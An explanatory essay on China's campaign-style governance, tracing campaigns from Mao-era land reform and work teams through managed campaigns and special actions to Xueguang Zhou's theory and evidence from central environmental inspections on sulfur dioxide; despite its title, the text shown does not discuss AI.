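# Campaign-style governance in China and what it suggests about AI safety

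## What is a campaign in Chinese government?

Campaign-style governance means pursuing a policy goal through a concentrated drive instead of through the everyday work of government offices. It has been common in the People's Republic of China since the state's founding in 1949. Communist Party leaders pick one priority, and for some months or years officials at every level devote staff, money and publicity to it, often setting normal procedure aside. Then the drive winds down and the officials return to other work. Chinese leaders have used campaigns to redistribute land, dig irrigation works, limit births, fight epidemics and punish corruption. How these drives work and what remains after them will partly determine whether the same state would attend steadily to a rare or slow-moving danger, such as the catastrophic risks of advanced AI.

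### Party and state, from Beijing to the village

Two parallel hierarchies govern China. The party sets direction and the government administers. The Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* calls this arrangement a "dual track". According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2025), the two hierarchies interlock all the way down to small towns, and the party post outranks the government post wherever they meet. In a county, for example, the party secretary is senior to the magistrate.

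China's central authorities in Beijing sit above 33 provincial-level units, followed by cities, counties and townships. Townships are the lowest formal tier of government, though the party also has branches in the villages below them. According to Wikipedia's *Politics of China*, each specialized local bureau answers equally to the local leader and to the matching office one level up. A county environment bureau therefore takes orders from both the county's leaders and the environment bureau above it, and the two may want different things.

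Party and state officials in China, known as cadres, owe their careers to their superiors. The party's Organization Department recruits them, trains them and assigns them to posts. Superiors also set cadre evaluation targets, which are measured goals that partly determine promotion and punishment. Political scientists call this upward accountability, because voters and courts have little say in an official's career. *Mass Movements and Rural Governance in Communist China, 1945-76* (Li Lifeng, 2013) shows that it reached down to the villages under Mao Zedong. The old rural gentry could bargain with officials because they had land, academic degrees and local standing. The village cadres who replaced them had only the party's appointment, and their superiors judged them by their loyalty and how thoroughly they carried out policy. These cadres sometimes stalled or pleaded special local conditions,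 but they had little to bargain with when new orders came.

### Campaigns and routine administration

The Chinese word for a campaign, *yundong*, also means a movement, so campaigns are easily confused with the protest movements that Western sociologists study. Li distinguishes the two by who starts them. People at the bottom or the margins of society start social movements, usually against some authority, while a ruling party starts a campaign and mobilizes ordinary people to take part. Li observes that villagers in Mao's campaigns could participate in politics as never before but were not free to stay out.

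Gordon Bennett gave the classic definition of a campaign, or yundong, in a 1976 monograph, which the Harvard political scientist Elizabeth Perry quotes in *From Mass Campaigns to Managed Campaigns* (2011). He defined it as a government-sponsored effort to "storm and eventually overwhelm strong but vulnerable barriers to the progress of socialism" by mobilizing the active commitment of the masses. That is, a campaign targets barriers that ordinary methods have not removed but a concentrated effort might.

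Bennett was describing Mao's China, and parts of the definition no longer fit. Later campaigns have pursued goals with no special link to socialism, and many have mobilized only officials. The contrast between campaigns and routine administration has held up better. Li bases it on a distinction from the American political scientist Frank Goodnow, who held that politics expresses the will of the state and administration carries it out. Under routine administration, standing offices with rules and budgets do their work without fresh orders. In a campaign, the leadership sets the goal and also directs the execution, command by command, bypassing offices that should have done the job unprompted. Li calls this an encroachment of politics on administration. For example, an inspector who visits every mine in a county on a fixed schedule is doing routine administration. If the county takes inspectors,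 police and clerks off their normal duties for three months to shut illegal mines, it is running a campaign, which is a time-limited, top-down drive that suspends routine administration to concentrate resources and attention on one priority.

In a 1977 book, Charles Cell divided campaigns by purpose into three types. Economic campaigns aim to increase construction and output, ideological campaigns aim to shape what people believe, and struggle campaigns target enemies. Cell thought the economic campaigns had gone best, with the major exception of the Great Leap Forward of 1958–60, which ended in famine.

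Julia Strauss (2006), in *Morality, Coercion and State Building by Campaign in the Early PRC*, looked at whom the party mobilized and found more variety in the 1950s than the famous cases suggest. Drives to register the population, build granaries and train police forces stayed almost wholly inside the bureaucracy. Others targeted the behavior of one group, such as opium addicts or intellectuals. Tree-planting and public-health drives enlisted officials and citizens together. Only the mass campaigns of 1950–53, including land reform, drew in huge numbers of townspeople and villagers, often at staged meetings where they accused landlords and other designated enemies to their faces. These campaigns were extremely violent. Strauss puts the deaths from land reform and the parallel campaign against "counter-revolutionaries" at between one million and more than five million. The range is wide because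 officials kept poor records.

### The stages of a campaign

In Bennett's account, as Perry summarizes it, a campaign begins with officials testing competing proposals in a few localities before the leadership commits itself. *Embracing Uncertainty* (Heilmann and Perry, 2011) traces this habit to the party's long rural war before 1949, when the party had to govern scattered base areas under very different conditions and learned to let them improvise within limits.

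Once the leadership decides on a policy, it reduces the task to a slogan and circulates a draft list of points to the relevant agencies. It names some places as key points (*zhongdian*), which receive attention first, and others as models (*dianxing*), which everyone else is supposed to copy. Cadres travel to these sites for intensive training, then return to run the campaign in their own districts.

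The regular party organization managed most campaigns from there. For the most important ones, higher authorities also sent out work teams, temporary groups of officials and helpers assigned one task in one place. *Making Communism Work* (Perry 2019) traces these teams to the Soviet Union, where the Bolsheviks sent armed brigades, largely of factory workers, to seize grain and later to force peasants into collective farms. The Chinese party kept the mobile teams but recruited peasants, students and teachers for them, trained these recruits to dress, eat and talk like villagers, and had them stay long enough to learn who was who.

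Perry describes the procedure the party worked out at Yancheng, in Jiangsu province, in 1941. A team of thirty to forty cadres arrived in a market town. Four or five stayed in an office there, and the rest went in groups of five or six to a site in each township. On their first day in a village they went door to door recording every household's class background. On the second they met the villagers in groups, listening for grievances and looking for likely activists. On the third they called a mass meeting and founded a peasant association. A rally and a march on selected landlords' houses followed, then a public "struggle session" against chosen victims, and finally a parade with drums and cymbals to spread the news to neighboring communities. The whole process usually took about ten days.

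Later teams stayed for weeks or months, which the party called "squatting on a point" (*dundian*). Their members lived, ate and worked with the villagers and cultivated activists, or "backbones", who could carry on the campaign among their neighbors. Because their home offices still paid them and they had no part in local feuds, they could override village leaders who resisted. But local powerholders could undo the work after a team left, so in late 1951 the party began sending unannounced follow-up teams to inspect. Perry reports that in most villages in Central-South China, four or more land reform teams came and went within about eighteen months.

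A campaign ends with a declaration of victory and demobilization. Li notes that land reform had a separate phase called "concluding land reform", which followed the initial redistribution, a review and an equalizing of plots. Strauss dates the nationwide completion of land reform to the end of 1952. Team members went back to their previous jobs. Those who served again did so with different colleagues, so no team became a permanent office.

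Within a few years this had become a fixed routine. In Hebei's provincial archive, Li found village reports from the campaign against counter-revolutionaries that describe almost the same steps as land reform. The team arrives, checks the class makeup of the village, interviews people, finds activists, chooses its targets and attacks them at meetings. It redistributes some property, reorganizes the party branch and the village government, and leaves. The Four Cleans campaign of 1963–65 had a different purpose, which was to expose corrupt and abusive village cadres. According to Perry, the party sent more than three and a half million people to the countryside for it. Li reports that it still looked like land reform all over again to many villagers in one Guangdong village.

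### Deng's instruction

The number of campaigns Mao's government ran depends on what one counts. Li cites a tally of more than sixty nationwide political campaigns between 1949 and 1976, while John Gardner, writing in 1969, already put the number of mass movements at over a hundred. In 1978, two years after Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping, who was becoming the country's dominant leader, declared the era of campaigns over. He told officials, "rely on the masses, but do not launch campaigns."

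Most scholars believed that this had happened, because engineers were replacing revolutionaries at the top of the party and a market economy seemed to need more predictable government. They recognized that the state still used campaign methods for birth control and in emergencies, such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and the SARS epidemic of 2003. In 1997 a party journal reported an at times intense "cry" for mass campaigns from some villagers, who remembered that campaigns had once made corrupt officials fear ordinary people.

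Perry argues that the break with campaigns was never as complete as it looked, even in economic policy. Some of the best evidence comes from the leaders themselves. Zhao Ziyang, a former party general secretary, recalled pointing out in January 1987 that the party had resolved to hold no more mass campaigns, yet people were used to the old ways and went back to them whenever they attacked anything. The diary of Li Peng, then premier, records a meeting on inflation in September 1988 at which someone proposed running a campaign without announcing it as one. The meeting turned tense, but Li Peng took on the job and within days had a plan for price inspections that included "keypoints", "breakthroughs" and encouragement to the masses to inform on offenders.

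These anecdotes are stronger evidence than similar vocabulary would be. Cadres might use Maoist words out of habit, but here senior leaders knew the method was forbidden, argued about it, and used it under another name.

### The New Socialist Countryside

Perry's main case is the program to "construct a New Socialist Countryside", which the party leader Hu Jintao and the premier Wen Jiabao launched in 2005. Coastal cities had grown rich in the 1990s while much of rural China fell behind. The program promised villages better roads and water supply, free compulsory schooling and cooperative medical care. Party organs quickly explained that the phrase came from the 1950s but insisted that the thinking behind it was completely new.

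Hu and Wen took up the theme in speeches five months before the party formally announced its "great historic mission" in October 2005. The slogan had twenty Chinese characters and covered production, living standards, rural manners, tidy villages and democratic management. The party's first policy document of 2006 made the program its plan of action for the next five years. Ahlers and Schubert record in *Building a New Socialist Countryside* (2009) that the National People's Congress, China's legislature, officially promulgated it that March.

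Trials and models appeared as Bennett's sequence would predict. The Ministry of Agriculture carried out its largest-ever survey of villages so that the leadership could choose its test sites and key points. The city of Guang'an, in Sichuan, used survey data to pick fifty fairly well-off villages as key points and sixty poor ones as test sites. The best-known model was Ganzhou, a city in Jiangxi province that had involved villagers in the work through "peasant councils". According to *China's Campaign to Build a New Socialist Countryside* (2015), Ganzhou's officials began with moderate change and an emphasis on participation. After the city became a national model, its policy grew more ambitious and more political, and the work became a top-down drive to demolish and rebuild villages. The article attributes this shift to the strength of the bureaucracy's mobilization, the weakness of the farmers'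 own organizations and a change in national priorities. In this case, then, promoting a successful trial changed it.

Perry calls the scale of the training that followed unmatched since Mao's time. Between April 2006 and January 2007, every county party secretary and county magistrate in China, more than 5,300 people, had to attend a special week-long course. Some went to the Central Party School in Beijing, some to a new branch at Jinggangshan, where the party had its first revolutionary base, and others to villages famous for keeping collective farming.

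Work teams came next. The city of Xuzhou, in Jiangsu, sent 3,078 of them, with 6,763 party members in all, to cover every village under its authority, and picked "backbones" among the residents for specific tasks. That was little more than two people per team, compared with the five or six who worked a single site at Yancheng in 1941. City agencies also sent about 10,000 cadres to "squat on a point" and educate local party members. These figures show how many people were sent, not how much work they did. Publicity was heavy everywhere. In Wuqi county, near the old revolutionary capital of Yan'an, officials held speech contests on the theme of "the party in my heart", staged locally written plays, and honored the most enthusiastic villagers at township meetings.

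Checking was more bureaucratic than the surprise visits of 1951. Ahlers and Schubert, who did fieldwork in two counties in 2008 and 2009, describe closer internal evaluation of projects, along with administrative reforms and transfers of money from higher levels of government to poor local ones.

The program's end was also less distinct. The leadership had said from the start that the task would take many years, and no victory celebration marked its end. Perry thought by 2011 that the program might already be losing momentum. About a decade after it began, a new leadership set out to "revitalise" the countryside. *"Revitalising" China's countryside*, published by Rural 21, introduces that plan with a question about old wine in new bottles.

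The program was run like a campaign, though Chinese leaders avoided the word. Every county chief in the country had to leave work for a week's training, and one city had to put two party members into each of its villages. Ordinary policy does not usually require such measures. Still, there is a reasonable case for not calling the program a campaign, since its five-year horizon and regular budget transfers look in part like ordinary development policy, and it meets the test of a time limit only loosely. The *Yan'an Daily* treated "mass campaign" as the name of an abuse, warning that some places had begun to show signs of one and that this called for vigilance.

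### From managed campaigns to special actions

Perry calls these drives managed campaigns. Their biggest difference from Mao's campaigns is the absence of class struggle. Officials still spoke constantly of "struggle" in the sense of effort (*fendou*), but never of "class struggle". Their slogan was a "harmonious society", and they did not promise instant utopia.

The planners were technocrats whose documents mixed revolutionary phrases with terms like "mechanisms" and "dynamics". One policy analyst complained that grassroots cadres thought a few showpiece villages would satisfy their superiors, when they should treat the whole job as "systems engineering". The planners also allowed more local variation than Mao's campaigns usually had. Ruijin, in Jiangxi, recognized eighteen types of model village, from tourist villages to industrial ones.

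They also borrowed freely, including from governments that Mao's generation had treated as enemies. In May 2005 the State Council, China's cabinet, sent a delegation to Seoul to study the New Village Movement, which the South Korean government under Park Chung-hee had run in the 1970s. The delegation came back full of praise. Chinese writers also recommended Taiwan's farmers' associations and China's rural reformers of the 1920s and 1930s as models. The Korean program appealed partly because an authoritarian government had run it in a historically Confucian society. One Chinese professor of public administration pointed out how much it resembled Mao's campaign to "Learn from Dazhai", a model farming village, so China was importing some practices similar to those it had officially given up.

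Managed campaigns still relied on intense propaganda and calls for sacrifice, still worked through models, work teams and backbones, and still gave overeager cadres opportunities to coerce people. They were also still meant to keep the bureaucracy from settling into inertia. But ordinary villagers responded less than their parents had, because they now had other ways of getting ahead. Perry concludes that grassroots officials have become both the main agents of campaigns and their main targets. This is the reverse of Deng's instruction, since the campaigns continue but rely much less on the masses.

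The drives that officials now call special actions (*zhuanxiang xingdong*) go further in that direction. "Action" is one of the milder words Perry found replacing *yundong*. A special action is usually a short enforcement campaign by one or more agencies, such as the internet regulator's current Qinglang ("Clear and Bright") series. Strauss, drawing on Melanie Manion's work on corruption, describes this type of post-Mao campaign as having no mass element; leaders direct the bureaucracy's attention to enforcing existing rules and laws. Officials apply those rules more strictly for a while, with little need for village activists or accusation meetings.

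The shift from crowds to technocrats to regulators has not been steady. In the early 1950s, officials were already mobilizing other officials to register people and build granaries, so special actions have a precedent under Mao. Older methods have also survived. Khrushchev and his successors in the Soviet Union largely gave up mobile brigades in favor of regular administration. In China, Perry finds, every leadership since Mao has returned to work teams, and under Xi Jinping, party leader since 2012, they have gone to villages again for the campaign against poverty.

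## Why does a state with a large bureaucracy keep launching campaigns?

The Stanford sociologist Xueguang Zhou thinks the size of China's bureaucracy is a large part of the reason its leaders turn to campaigns. In China Leadership Monitor's *Interview with Xueguang Zhou* (2020), he repeats an estimate that China has about as many civil servants as Great Britain has people. The country has an office for nearly every job its campaigns have tried to do, including environment bureaus, mine inspectors and health departments. Leaders who want cleaner air or safer mines could tell these offices to do their work instead of launching a campaign.

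### The soulstealing scare of 1768

Zhou's *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China* (2022) starts well before the Communist Party, with a sorcery panic that the historian Philip Kuhn reconstructed in *Soulstealers* (1990). In March 1768, people in southern China began accusing strangers of stealing men's souls by clipping the ends of their braids. The Manchu rulers of the Qing dynasty made Chinese men wear the braid as a sign of submission.

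The county officials who dealt with the accused mostly judged the cases well. They saw them as isolated incidents with no political meaning, and they noticed when a confession was coerced. But they also had to decide whether to tell their superiors. An official who reported a false alarm would seem to lack judgment, while one who kept quiet could later be charged with concealment. Some tried to keep the cases from reaching their superiors.

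The Qianlong emperor heard of it anyway. He suspected a rebellion behind the sorcery, and he took the officials' silence as proof that they were shirking. He sent stern decrees down the hierarchy, ordered a hunt for the ringleaders and punished officials who seemed slow. Officials at every level then set aside their own judgment and went looking for plotters, some eagerly and others because it was safer. By November it was clear there was no plot. The emperor called off the hunt and punished several senior officials as scapegoats.

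The emperor could not tell a prudent official from a negligent one, because neither sent him anything. Zhou's theory is largely about why China's rulers keep ending up in this position. One dramatic episode cannot show how common the problem is, although Zhou points to similar imperial interventions during famines.

### How leaders lose control

The first difficulty is scale. In 1768 one governor-general was responsible for three provinces with more than seventy million people, over twice the population of France. News of a sorcery case passed through the county, region and province before it reached the emperor, and officials at each level could reinterpret it or hold it back.

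Any large organization has this problem, but Zhou argues that it is worse in the Chinese government. A company whose managers mislead its owners will eventually lose business to a competitor, but the government has no competitors, so its failures accumulate. Conditions also vary so much from place to place that local officials have to adapt central policy, and the central government can't easily tell adaptation from disobedience. Adding inspectors helps only up to a point, because someone has to check the inspectors too.

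Local officials also protect one another. Most spend their careers in one jurisdiction or move up a single level, so they know the people directly above and below them. When a uniform policy from Beijing does not suit local conditions, they comply on paper, do something more workable and hide the difference. Zhou told China Leadership Monitor that higher authorities generally know about this and often take part. The system depends on this to some extent, because it lets Beijing keep its formal authority while counties solve their own problems.

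Leaders who try to regain control through stricter targets can make matters worse. In a separate study of local governments, Zhou found that centralization and stronger incentives had greatly increased collusion among them. This makes sense if a county official and the city official above both lose when the county misses its target, because higher stakes give them more reason to agree to report that the county met it.

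### Overriding routine

A campaign gets around these local alliances by changing who holds power over the work. The model in *Modes of Governance in the Chinese Bureaucracy* has three parties, which are a principal (such as the central government), a supervisor (such as a province or city) and an agent (such as a county). They divide three "control rights" among themselves:

- **Goal setting** is the right to decide what the agent must achieve.
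- **Inspection** is the right to check whether the agent has achieved it.
- **Incentive provision** is the right to reward or punish the agent for the result.

Suppose Beijing sets a pollution target but leaves inspection and rewards to the city. The city then has good reason to accept flattering reports from its counties. In a campaign, Beijing sends its own inspectors to the county and punishes the county's leaders itself, so the city's opinion no longer matters much. Zhou uses the term "tight coupling" for this arrangement, in which the higher authority temporarily holds the rights to set targets, inspect, and reward or punish. At other times the arrangement is looser, and lower levels hold some of these rights. *Choice and Transformation of China's Governance Modes* (Yao, Cui and colleagues, 2021) turns this scheme into a formal model of contracts between three levels of government, to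 work out when the arrangement is likely to change.

Campaigns can loosen control as well as tighten it. In Zhou's example, Deng Xiaoping's leadership used the drive for "ideological liberation" in the early reform period to push a cautious bureaucracy away from Mao-era habits and toward the market.

Leaders elsewhere also distrust their bureaucracies, so Zhou has to explain why Chinese officials let themselves be overridden. Zhou draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who held that modern officials obey a superior because rules give that superior authority. Officials can cite the same rules to refuse an improper order. Chinese officials, whose power is delegated by the emperor or the party, have much less protection of this kind against the superiors who decide their careers. This accountability to superiors makes them timid in ordinary times, which produces the inertia that leaders complain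 about. It also makes them rush to comply, often excessively, once a superior's wishes become clear, so leaders can overcome the inertia by making their wishes known.

The emperor could claim to be the son of heaven, while the party claims what Weber called charisma of office, meaning that people attribute extraordinary gifts to an institution instead of a person. Zhou notes that the party also has the practical advantage of a second hierarchy, which the emperor lacked. It runs through every government department and can move people from one to another. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the province where Zhou did fieldwork sent officials to every township in the areas around the capital to keep order. County leaders there copied the method and sent their own staff into every village. This went on for several months.

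### Why campaigns stop, and when they start

Zhou argues that leaders don't override routine all the time, even if they can, because campaigns cause problems of their own. Some officials stop using their judgment and go too far. The Qianlong emperor complained that if he was lenient in one or two cases, all his officials would "scurry to be lenient", and that the same happened with strictness. Others use the emergency to settle scores or pursue their own interests. At some point leaders have less control than they had before the campaign, so they let the ordinary offices take over again. These offices haven't changed, so the old problems start to build up again.

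Zhou names three situations that set off a new campaign. The first is a crisis or disaster that routine administration cannot handle. The second is a crisis that exposes failures in routine administration itself, as the emperor believed the sorcery scare had done. The third is a major policy change that existing routines are not suited to, such as the turn to the market.

Qi Fanhua, a professor of public administration at Renmin University, proposes using campaigns only for emergencies such as floods, earthquakes and epidemics, and leaving recurring problems such as food safety and pollution to standing rules. The legal scholar Feng Jia summarizes the proposal in *Reflections on China's Campaign-Style Environmental Governance and the Way Forward* (2019). Even in an emergency, Qi adds, the result depends on how good routine government was beforehand.

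Almost any campaign responds to a crisis, a failure or a new policy, so these three triggers are more useful for classifying past campaigns than for predicting new ones. Zhou's account of where campaigns come from is easier to test. If it is right, campaigns should become rarer when rules start to protect officials from their superiors, and more common when power becomes more centralized.

Ouyang (2014), in *论基层运动型治理* ("On Grassroots Campaign-Style Governance"), objects instead that a county often has no routine for a campaign to interrupt. Ouyang describes an acquaintance in a county tourism bureau who mostly talked about demolition, industrial parks and village aid. These were the county's "central work", which every department had to help with, and when one piece of it ended, another began. The county made March 2013 its "assault month" for land acquisition and demolition. A deputy party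 secretary was in command, department heads led teams, and everyone had a quota.

Ouyang concludes that such drives are a normal administrative tool. They rely on performance scores and pay, with little ideology and hardly any public involvement. When officials tried to enlist villagers in building the New Socialist Countryside, villagers asked who would work unpaid when a day's work elsewhere earned more than a hundred yuan. This is a fair correction to Zhou's theory, which fits the relationship between Beijing and its officials better than daily life in a county. Zhou partly accepts the point, writing that campaigns have become more frequent and routine, and expects them to lose force as a result.

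### Too few inspectors

A simpler explanation is that the Chinese state has never had enough money or people to enforce all its rules at once. Feng Jia traces the idea to a 1990 article by Wang Huning, then an academic at Fudan University and later a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body. Wang argued that campaigns arise because governing a very large society takes more resources than the state has, and that leaders' preferences have little to do with it.

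This is a serious argument because a bureau with too few inspectors to deter every factory can still deter some by concentrating its visits. Suppose a factory saves 100 yuan a month by polluting and pays a fine of 500 yuan if inspectors catch it. The local bureau can visit 10% of the factories each month. If it spreads the visits evenly, each factory expects to pay 50 yuan in fines, which is less than it saves, so every factory pollutes. If the bureau concentrates on 40% of the factories, each of those has a 25% chance of a visit and an expected fine of 125 yuan, so they comply. With two and a half times as many inspectors, the bureau could deter every factory all year and would not need campaigns.

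The explanation therefore implies that campaigns should become rarer as the state grows richer, starting in the places and departments with the most staff. Ren makes a version of this argument about the reform era in *运动式治理与制度建设* ("Campaign-Style Governance and Institution Building"). China had to build the institutions of a market economy while coping with the problems those institutions were meant to handle. Campaigns kept results acceptable in the meantime and gave officials time to experiment. China should need fewer campaigns once the new institutions work.

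China is far richer than it was in 1990, but in 2017 Chang Jiwen, of the State Council's Development Research Center, still gave much the same explanation for environmental campaigns. According to Feng Jia, Chang thought the government had set environmental goals that the economy and technology of the time could not meet. *Element Composition and Logical Realization of Resource Allocation in Mobilized Governance* (Wen and Hao, 2017) applied the scarcity argument to a drive in Wuhan, one of China's largest cities, to win the title of "National Civilized City". Resources can remain scarce as the economy grows if ambitions grow equally fast, but if the scarcity argument allows for this, it no longer predicts when campaigns should fade.

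It also fits the soulstealing case badly. County officials in 1768 had enough resources to handle the accusations and had largely done so. During the campaign, officials put a great deal of effort into pursuing a conspiracy that did not exist.

Li Ganjie, a former environment minister whose views Feng Jia also summarizes, blames campaign-style enforcement on officials who neglected pollution in normal times, an explanation closer to Zhou's. Local party and government leaders wanted growth, and the environment offices under them ignored pollution. More inspectors would not have changed much while those leaders preferred lax enforcement.

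### Habits of revolution

Other scholars point to the party's own history. In *群众动员与动员式治理* ("Mass Mobilization and Mobilized Governance"), Wang Weihua (2014) argues that the party learned to mobilize people during its long revolution and found the skill just as useful once it was in power. This would help explain why the state keeps launching campaigns, since governments tend to keep using methods they are good at.

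In a 2011 account that Ouyang summarizes, Feng Shizheng argues that the new state of 1949 had a mission to remake society and based its right to rule on having the extraordinary gifts this required. It therefore needed large achievements to justify itself, and its organization could push aside rules and professional boundaries to get them. No single campaign could last, because officials substituted their own goals for the original one and politics overrode expertise, so campaigns alternated with ordinary administration. Feng expected that the state's special aura would become ordinary over time, and that campaigns would grow milder and less frequent until they died out.

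Campaigns may also damage the institutions that would otherwise replace them. Li Lifeng, in an article reprinted in a Fudan University digest, describes this happening in villages under Mao. Once a work team had left, the village cadres had little to do and became slack, which gave the party a reason to send another team. Campaigns could therefore outlast the revolutionary spirit they came from, and need not decline as Feng Shizheng forecast.

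The revolution cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because the Qing court had no revolutionary tradition and its earlier hunt for soulstealers had much in common with later campaigns. The revolution is more useful for explaining the form of modern campaigns, such as their use of work teams and activists.

### Showing resolve and testing loyalty

Chinese officials receive more orders than they can carry out, and they have to guess which ones their superiors are serious about. Another document does little to help them, but when leaders launch a campaign that takes staff off other work and ruins some careers, officials can infer that they mean it. According to Zhou, a main purpose of the fanfare is to convey the "resolve" of higher authorities to every level. Harshly punishing a few people also shows everyone else what is now forbidden, since the same conduct can pass as sensible adaptation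 one year and as a crime the next.

The public can be an audience too. In the same Fudan University digest, Tang Huangfeng argues that the "strike hard" campaigns against crime restored the authority of the party and the government when disorder had put it in doubt. In the year before the 2001 campaign, the number of criminal cases that police opened rose by 50 percent. In a government survey in October 2001, 81.4 percent of more than 100,000 respondents said they felt safe or basically safe, and by 2003 the figure was 91.2 percent. Tang gives no figure from before the campaign, and publicity can make people feel safer, as can a fall in crime. But if the purpose was to reassure people, publicity would have been enough. *中國網絡的運動式治理* (2013) ("Campaign-Style Governance of China's Internet") similarly attributes the popularity of internet clean-ups to their speed and visible results, which the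 government can turn into legitimacy.

Campaigns can also sort officials by obedience, since those who hesitate over a doubtful order stand out from those who carry it out with enthusiasm. Zhou told China Leadership Monitor that new leaders use campaigns to replace the previous cohort of officials with people who identify more with the new leadership. Land reform offers some support for this kind of political explanation. Li Lifeng found that most villages had roughly equal landholdings after the first round or two, but the party kept sending teams for further rounds. Li argues that the extra rounds renewed popular support and let the party discipline or replace village leaders.

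However, a campaign is a rather blunt test of loyalty. When everyone is afraid, everyone complies, so the leader learns who is frightened rather than who is loyal. The officials who hunted soulstealers in 1768 did not become trustworthy by doing so.

If signalling is the main motive, campaigns should be most common when a leader is new or insecure and should taper off once the leader's authority is secure. Ambitious local officials would follow a shorter cycle. *Charismatic, Career Incentives and National Campaign* argues that these officials launch campaigns early in their terms, when a striking result most improves their chances of promotion, so campaigns return whenever new officials take office.

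### Campaigns under Xi Jinping

These expectations are hard to check because there is no agreed way to count campaigns. If Ouyang's county is typical, there are now too many small local campaigns to count.

Still, campaigns show no sign at the national level of the decline that Feng Shizheng expected. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has been running since 2012. In early 2018 the Tsinghua University professor Sun Liping wrote about what he called the "movement method" of government, and China Media Project connected his essay to the recent eviction of migrants from Beijing and a new campaign to "sweep the black", meaning organized crime. By 2025 officials were also using campaigns against their own "digital formalism", meaning box-ticking done on screens. Zhang Jingyu and two colleagues, in the Journal of Public Administration (2025), analyzed why this "special rectification" works. Zhou judges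 that Xi has greatly strengthened the party's capacity to mobilize and its tools for campaigns.

Feng Shizheng was right that campaigns would become milder after Mao, without class struggle or mass violence, but wrong that they would die out. The scarcity explanation is also doubtful, because more money and staff should have reduced the need for campaigns unless the state's ambitions rose to match. Signalling explains the burst of activity when Xi took office well, but it is less able to explain why campaigns continue long after he removed his rivals, unless he never came to trust the bureaucracy.

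Zhou's theory fits the evidence best. Power has become more centralized and campaigns have remained common, as the theory would suggest. But this is a single case, and Zhou did not foresee all of it. In a 2012 article excerpted in the Fudan University digest, Zhou wrote that campaigns faced a deep crisis and would be hard to sustain because they clashed with legal authority and an increasingly plural society. The state has sustained them by restricting both legal authority and social pluralism.

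The explanations are also largely compatible. Limited staff make concentrated effort attractive, the revolution supplied the methods, and leaders want officials to notice them. Zhou adds an explanation of why nothing in the system stops leaders from launching campaigns.

### Is this peculiar to China?

Perry's *Missionaries of the Party* describes Chinese work teams as taking on urgent tasks that the regular bureaucracy seems unable or unwilling to handle. Any government might want such help, and governments everywhere create temporary bodies for urgent work. Perry (2024) weighs the benefits and drawbacks of the Chinese teams against the practices of other Communist and non-Communist systems.

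The Soviet Union is hard to reconcile with any of the explanations so far. It was vast, revolutionary and centralized, and its officials answered to their superiors, yet it largely gave up mobile brigades after Stalin. Its leaders still ran other kinds of campaign, such as Mikhail Gorbachev's against alcohol in 1985. South Korea ran the New Village Movement under Park Chung-hee, whose government was anti-communist and ruled a much smaller country. A state therefore doesn't seem to need great size or a revolutionary past to run campaigns, and having both does not guarantee that it will keep using China's methods.

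Public attention also surges and fades in democracies. The American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in a 1972 essay on public concern about the environment. At first, only specialists care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident of a quick solution. People gradually discover how much the solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever is causing the problem. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. The old problem then gets only occasional attention, though Downs observed that the agencies and programs founded during the period of enthusiasm usually survive and still have some effect.

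Downs's cycle resembles the course of a Chinese campaign closely enough to rule out the idea that short attention spans are peculiar to China. But Downs describes the public's attention, which politicians and the press follow or try to stir up, whereas in China the leadership's attention is mainly what matters. A problem there can therefore remain a priority after the public has lost interest, or never become one despite wide concern.

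Democratic and Chinese governments also differ in how they act on a problem once it has their attention. A democratic government can redeploy staff quickly in a flood or a war, but for most problems it has to pass a law, fund a program or set up an agency. This is slow, and the law, program or agency remains when interest fades. Chinese leaders can do all of these things too, but they can also immediately reassign people who already work for them, as Ouyang's county did when it sent its tourism bureau to help with demolitions. Those people can return to their usual work just as quickly.

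## Do the effects last once a campaign ends?

Some of what officials achieve in a campaign may outlast it. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep it, while one that closed for a month can reopen. The best evidence on whether the gains last comes from China's central environmental inspections, in which teams from Beijing have toured the provinces since 2016. Air monitors were running before, during and after each visit, so researchers can compare pollution across the three periods.

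### How the inspections worked

In January 2013, fine-particle pollution in Beijing reached nearly 22 times the World Health Organization's guideline. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2023) attributes the inspections to this "airpocalypse" and further smog alerts in 2015. A trial in Hebei, the province surrounding Beijing, began around the start of 2016. Four batches of inspections followed, and by September 2017 inspectors had reached all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China.

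The teams had far more authority than a local environment bureau. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, note that the teams were led by serving or recently retired leaders of provincial or ministerial rank and acted on behalf of the party's central leadership and the State Council. They spent about a month in each province, where they questioned officials, visited plants unannounced and took complaints from residents. The province then had 30 working days to submit a plan for fixing the problems they had found.

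In the first round the teams received about 135,000 complaints. The authorities punished some 29,000 companies, fined them 1.43 billion yuan (about $224 million) in total, and detained 1,527 people. They also held 18,199 officials accountable, 875 of whom ranked at least as high as a county's top leaders.

### Sulfur dioxide around coal plants

The most careful test concerns sulfur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that harms the heart and lungs. It stays in the air only briefly, so a monitor near a power plant gives a good idea of the plant's recent emissions. Karplus and Wu (2023), in *Dynamic responses of SO2 pollution to China's environmental inspections*, used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in pollution in inspected cities with the change over the same period in cities that the teams had not yet reached. Anything that affected all the cities equally,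 such as a national fall in demand for electricity, cancels out.

The comparison is fair only if Beijing did not send its teams to the dirtiest or cleanest places first. In an earlier draft, *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (2020), Karplus and Wu argue that it did not, because every province would be visited and officials chose the order for other reasons, such as regional variety. The draft covers 973 plants in 89 cities. It counts each inspection as starting six weeks before the team arrived, in case plants heard about it and cleaned up early. It also weights the comparison plants to resemble the inspected ones in age, ownership, earlier pollution and several other respects.

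In the published results, sulfur dioxide around coal plants during the one-month inspections was on average 25–52% lower than in cities not yet inspected. After the inspectors left, 54–62% of that reduction disappeared. At the midpoints of both ranges, a pollution level of 100 would fall to about 61 during the inspection, then rise to about 84.

Karplus and Wu think most plants achieved the reduction with equipment they already had. A coal plant can remove sulfur dioxide from its exhaust with a scrubber, but the 2020 draft cites an estimate that running one costs the equivalent of a quarter of a generator's profit margin. Plants with scrubbers could sell their electricity at a higher price, though it was unclear whether anyone checked that the scrubbers were on. *The Tradeoffs of the Political Regulation Wave* similarly describes polluters leaving expensive treatment equipment off when enforcement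 relaxes.

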